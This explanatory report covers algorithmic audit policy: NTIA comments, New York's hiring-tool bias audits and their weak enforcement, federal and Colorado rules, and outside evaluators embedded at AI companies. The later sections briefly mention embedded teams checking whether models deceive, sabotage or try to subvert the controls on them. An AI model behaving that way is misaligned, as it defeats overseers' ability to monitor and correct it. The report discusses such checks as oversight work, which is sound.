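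Supporters of mandates doubted that companies would do enough voluntarily. The Chamber said companies had strong legal and reputational incentives to avoid harm. Schwartz and Brookman replied that Facebook had failed to act on harms it knew about, as the whistleblower Frances Haugen revealed. They added that Amazon and Clearview AI had for years refused to submit their facial recognition systems to NIST's tests, though Clearview later did. The Leadership Conference noted that industry had opposed even a limited California bill requiring some risk assessments before use. Reputational incentives also work best when outsiders can see the harm, and rejected job applicants usually cannot see it.

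The Chamber said audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and might push small firms to merge or stay out of the market. Schwartz and Brookman agreed that the costs would be significant, citing an FTC representative's similar estimate, more than a decade old, for privacy audits of Google and Facebook. They thought broader audits could now cost substantially more. But they argued that AI also imposes costs on society that its makers do not pay, and that regulators could reserve expensive requirements for risky systems.

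EPIC could not rely on that second reply, because it wanted to cover every deployer regardless of how sensitive the use was. Instead, it proposed that the federal government provide training and auditing resources, including staff, to narrow the gap between large and small organisations. The government would also fund independent auditors and technologists to examine systems used by government and by small and medium-sized businesses. This would help small firms and make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. EPIC did not estimate the cost, which could be very large if every small employer with a hiring tool needed an audit each year. The government would also again be paying for its own audit whenever publicly funded auditors examined a government system.

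The Center for Data Innovation (2023) argued that regulators should enforce existing law and look for gaps before writing new rules, and that any new rules should cover specific uses in specific sectors. Like EPIC, it wanted oversight to focus on deployers, but it wanted penalties to depend on the harm done and on whether the deployer was negligent or intended the harm. Schwartz and Brookman agreed that civil rights law already applies to algorithms, but thought the law was better at establishing discrimination afterwards than at preventing it.

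The Center for Data Innovation's harder objection is that fairness has no single measure for an auditor to check. It imagines two housing authorities that use AI to distribute assistance. One tries to minimise evictions, and the other helps families in order of risk, highest first, until the money runs out. Both systems could work perfectly and still help very different people, and auditing them every year would not settle which is fairer. EPIC avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on disparate impact, a measure from civil rights law, but choosing that measure is a value judgment that an auditor cannot make on technical grounds.

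The Center for Data Innovation also described a harm that audits of individual companies could miss. More than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor's tools to screen résumés. Research by Kleinberg and Raghavan suggests that hiring decisions can get worse overall when many firms share a tool, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. The Center cited this as a reason not to rush into regulating individual companies. The same concern could equally justify monitoring the whole market, since every employer might pass its own audit.

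In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, Chilson and Rinehart (2023) went furthest in opposing mandates. Writing for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, they called markets the primary source of accountability, because a company that disappoints its customers loses them. They argued that government should first identify a market failure, then show that its remedy would work and be worth the cost. Otherwise, they warned, companies will concentrate on ticking boxes, and large firms will shape rules that keep out competitors. They accepted that markets can fail when customers cannot judge quality or when a product affects people who did not buy it. Hiring tools seem to meet the second condition, since employers buy them to screen applicants.

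They also cited a study in which 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for government services. The teams' results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. If auditors vary as much, a difference between two yearly audits might reflect a new auditor rather than a change in the system. The comparison is inexact because those teams chose their own statistical models, while a fixed calculation such as the four-fifths ratio leaves an auditor much less freedom. Still, the study is a strong argument for agreeing on the method before comparing results from different years.

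Chilson and Rinehart made an exception for government. They thought checks from outside the market were "critical" there because agencies have no customers to lose. They also thought Congress, inspectors general and other oversight bodies needed timely information about how agencies use AI, but did not suggest how often agencies should provide it.

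## What happened where repeated checks were tried?

New York City has required a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools since July 2023. This is the closest thing to a trial of the annual audits that EPIC wanted, although the city council passed the law in 2021, before NTIA's inquiry. Researchers and state auditors have since learned a good deal about whether employers publish their audits and whether the city checks them, but much less about whether a yearly audit detects when a tool has changed.

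### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* called the law one of the first in the world to mandate an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

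The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that the city reads that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law does not apply to an employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is covered, and an outsider can hardly tell how much a recruiter defers to a score.

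The city's rules require the auditor to calculate the same kind of ratio as under the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample.

A ratio based on the median score can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are from group A and 4 from group B, the ratio of interview rates is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

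Pooled data can have a similar effect. The rules let an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' data, provided it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. In the earlier example, the tool came to select 210 of 500 applicants from group A and 145 of 500 from group B, a ratio of 0.69. Suppose the vendor adds another customer's records, in which the tool selected 400 of 1,000 from group A and 380 of 1,000 from group B. The combined ratio is 0.86, and the first employer can publish that number.

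The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, which DLA Piper describes as a right to "opt out", but the city's rules say that the employer need not offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although a rejected applicant might use the number in a discrimination case. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether high scorers turn out to be better workers. EPIC's proposed audits would have covered accuracy as well as bias. An update to the tool doesn't trigger a new audit.

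*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may exclude particular periods of historical data if the summary discloses this. Such gaps make it harder to tell when a disparity caused by drift began.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas.ai, collected audits done under New York's law while building software to automate them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they call the calculations the law requires a minimum set of tests, and they list demographic coverage and data reliability among the problems other cities should address. Eticas.ai has a commercial interest in how those cities write their laws, though the gaps in New York's law are visible from the rules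 themselves.

### How many employers published audits

The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, some of them from Data & Society. They had 155 student investigators search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant would, and record how easy these were to find and use. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

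The study doesn't show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer may have no automated hiring tool, may have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered, or may be ignoring the law. Nobody can tell which from the website. Wright and colleagues named this problem "null compliance". Employers have so much discretion over whether the law applies to them that a missing audit is not evidence of a violation.

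Nearly all of the 18 audits reported ratios above 0.8. These ratios can't be treated as a representative sample of the tools in use, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, and in either case its audit would not be among the 18. Most of the tools may still have been fair by this measure.

### How well the city enforced the law

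In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". The department depended mostly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

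A complaint system was a poor fit for this law. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025), noted that applicants often don't know an AI tool is screening them. The department had particular trouble finding violations where employers had disclosed nothing, so an employer that published a flawed audit was easier to catch than one that published none.

The department did little better with the audits it could see. It reviewed those of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of these may involve the same company, and nobody had established that any was a violation. Even so, borderline judgments can't explain such a large difference. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

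The city accepted most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advised employers to expect stronger and more structured enforcement. The department promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, hold interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. The demonstrations may matter most, because they could show an inspector how much a score counts in practice. Coverage depends on that fact, and an inspector can't learn it from a website. If inspections became likely, an employer that kept quiet would risk fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

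### What New York's experience shows about yearly audits

Most of these results concern employers' discretion and weak enforcement. The missing reports, the misrouted calls and the 16 or more overlooked problems would have been just as troubling whether the law required an audit every month or only once. Requiring audits more often would not help an applicant whose employer had decided it was exempt.

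The median test, the pooled data and the absence of a pass mark are faults in the audit's design. More frequent audits would not fix them, because the auditor would repeat the same calculation. These faults are consistent with AI Now's complaint that bias tests reduce fairness to numbers, but a better calculation would fix some of them. For example, an auditor could compare the people who actually got interviews and report each employer's ratio separately.

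There is almost no evidence about the yearly interval. *Null Compliance* appeared less than a year after enforcement began, too early to follow many tools from one audit to the next. To learn whether a second audit was worth doing, a researcher would need successive audits of the same tool, done in the same way, and preferably monthly records showing how long any disparity lasted. The public summaries do not provide this information.

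### Federal agencies

The federal government tried a broader set of checks on its own AI systems. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10 on how agencies should manage AI. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps the same basic structure but gives agencies more discretion.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
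| Impact assessment | Before use, covering purpose, risks and quality of data | Similar, with costs, a plan for reassessment and written acceptance of the risk |
| Monitoring | Continuing, with a human review at least yearly and after significant changes | Continuing, with periodic human review and no fixed interval |
| Appeal | Notice of adverse decisions, human reconsideration and an opt-out, with exceptions | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |

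M-24-10 required a yearly review, a review after significant changes and continuing monitoring, so it covered the main meanings of continuous auditing. The 2025 memorandum weakened this by dropping the yearly minimum, so an agency can now call a review "periodic" whether it happens every six months or every four years. It also dropped the separate duties to assess effects on equity and to offer an opt-out, but it kept the appeal, which Local Law 144 never had.

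Neither memorandum required the kind of audit EPIC meant. The independent reviewer could be another official in the same agency who had not worked on the system. Both memoranda apply mainly where the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, so coverage again depends largely on the user's own judgment. New York employers can exempt themselves under a similar test.

Agencies had until early April 2026 to apply the M-25-21 practices to their high-impact systems, obtain a waiver or stop using the systems. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they did, because agencies send the supporting evidence to OMB and do not have to publish their impact assessments or monitoring results. Agencies do publish summaries of waivers and yearly inventories of their AI uses. From an inventory, readers can learn that an agency reported completing an assessment, but not what the assessor found or whether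 the agency changed anything.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a law requiring repeated checks of AI systems but repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have made deployers of high-risk systems complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the replacement, SB 26-189, as narrower. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) lists the deployer's duties under the new law as keeping records, giving notice before using a tool for a consequential decision, explaining an adverse result within 30 days, correcting wrong data and offering meaningful human review. It does not list a yearly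 assessment. Individuals cannot sue under the law, and until 2030 a company generally has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts. As of early December 2026, the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that final rules would arrive only shortly before that date. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

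### Evaluators inside AI companies

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggested a different model in its 2023 comment to NTIA. It pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places teams of supervisors inside large banks. These teams can ask questions as they come up, without waiting for the next audit or relying on the documents the bank chooses to send.

Three years later the largest AI companies began something similar. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervision as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that began as ARC's evaluations group. This shared history makes the resemblance less surprising, but it does not show that the comment to NTIA led to the arrangement.

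Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives the company's reasons for using independent evaluators. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine.

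Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require certain redactions.

METR published two reports on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it extensive internal data. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended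 on them, so readers can tell whether they are being asked to trust conclusions based on evidence they can't see.

In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But unlike the company, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An auditor beholden to the company would probably have left that out. This is a single case, though, and an evaluator's willingness to criticise is easier to judge after several years of renewals.

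OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI decides each assessor's access according to the evaluation that assessor is doing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

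The assessors have published some of their terms. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

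Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves each participating staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its team will examine at least one. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, which removes one conflict of interest that had worried Data & Society.

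These visits differ in how continuous they are. Amodei promised ongoing access, which comes closest to constant monitoring by an outsider. A visit of six weeks or four months is a long audit, and it can miss anything that changes after the team leaves. EconoTimes also reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A resident team that designs a new investigation each time may learn a lot about the company but be unable to tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's.

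METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. Supervisors have legal powers to see records and order changes, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it, and adds that METR has acknowledged close social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR can tell the public more than supervisors can, since they normally keep their findings about a bank confidential, but it cannot make Anthropic act on a finding.

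That falls short of what several commenters asked for in 2023. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted designers and deployers held accountable when they fail to show that their products are safe and effective, but here a bad report has no fixed consequence. Under the definitions Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini used, an evaluator working under an agreement with the company is not fully a third party, even if unpaid. Legislation could make some of this mandatory. 葉 reports that Illinois has enacted an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requiring independent third-party audits every year.

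A legal mandate would still leave out the people Data & Society had in mind. The embedded teams look for deception, sabotage and monitoring failures inside the developer's systems, and a rejected job applicant has no way to bring them a complaint. They also work at the developer, while much of the harm commenters described happens at the deployer, such as an employer that sets the passing score. Transluce partly accepts this criticism, writing that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".
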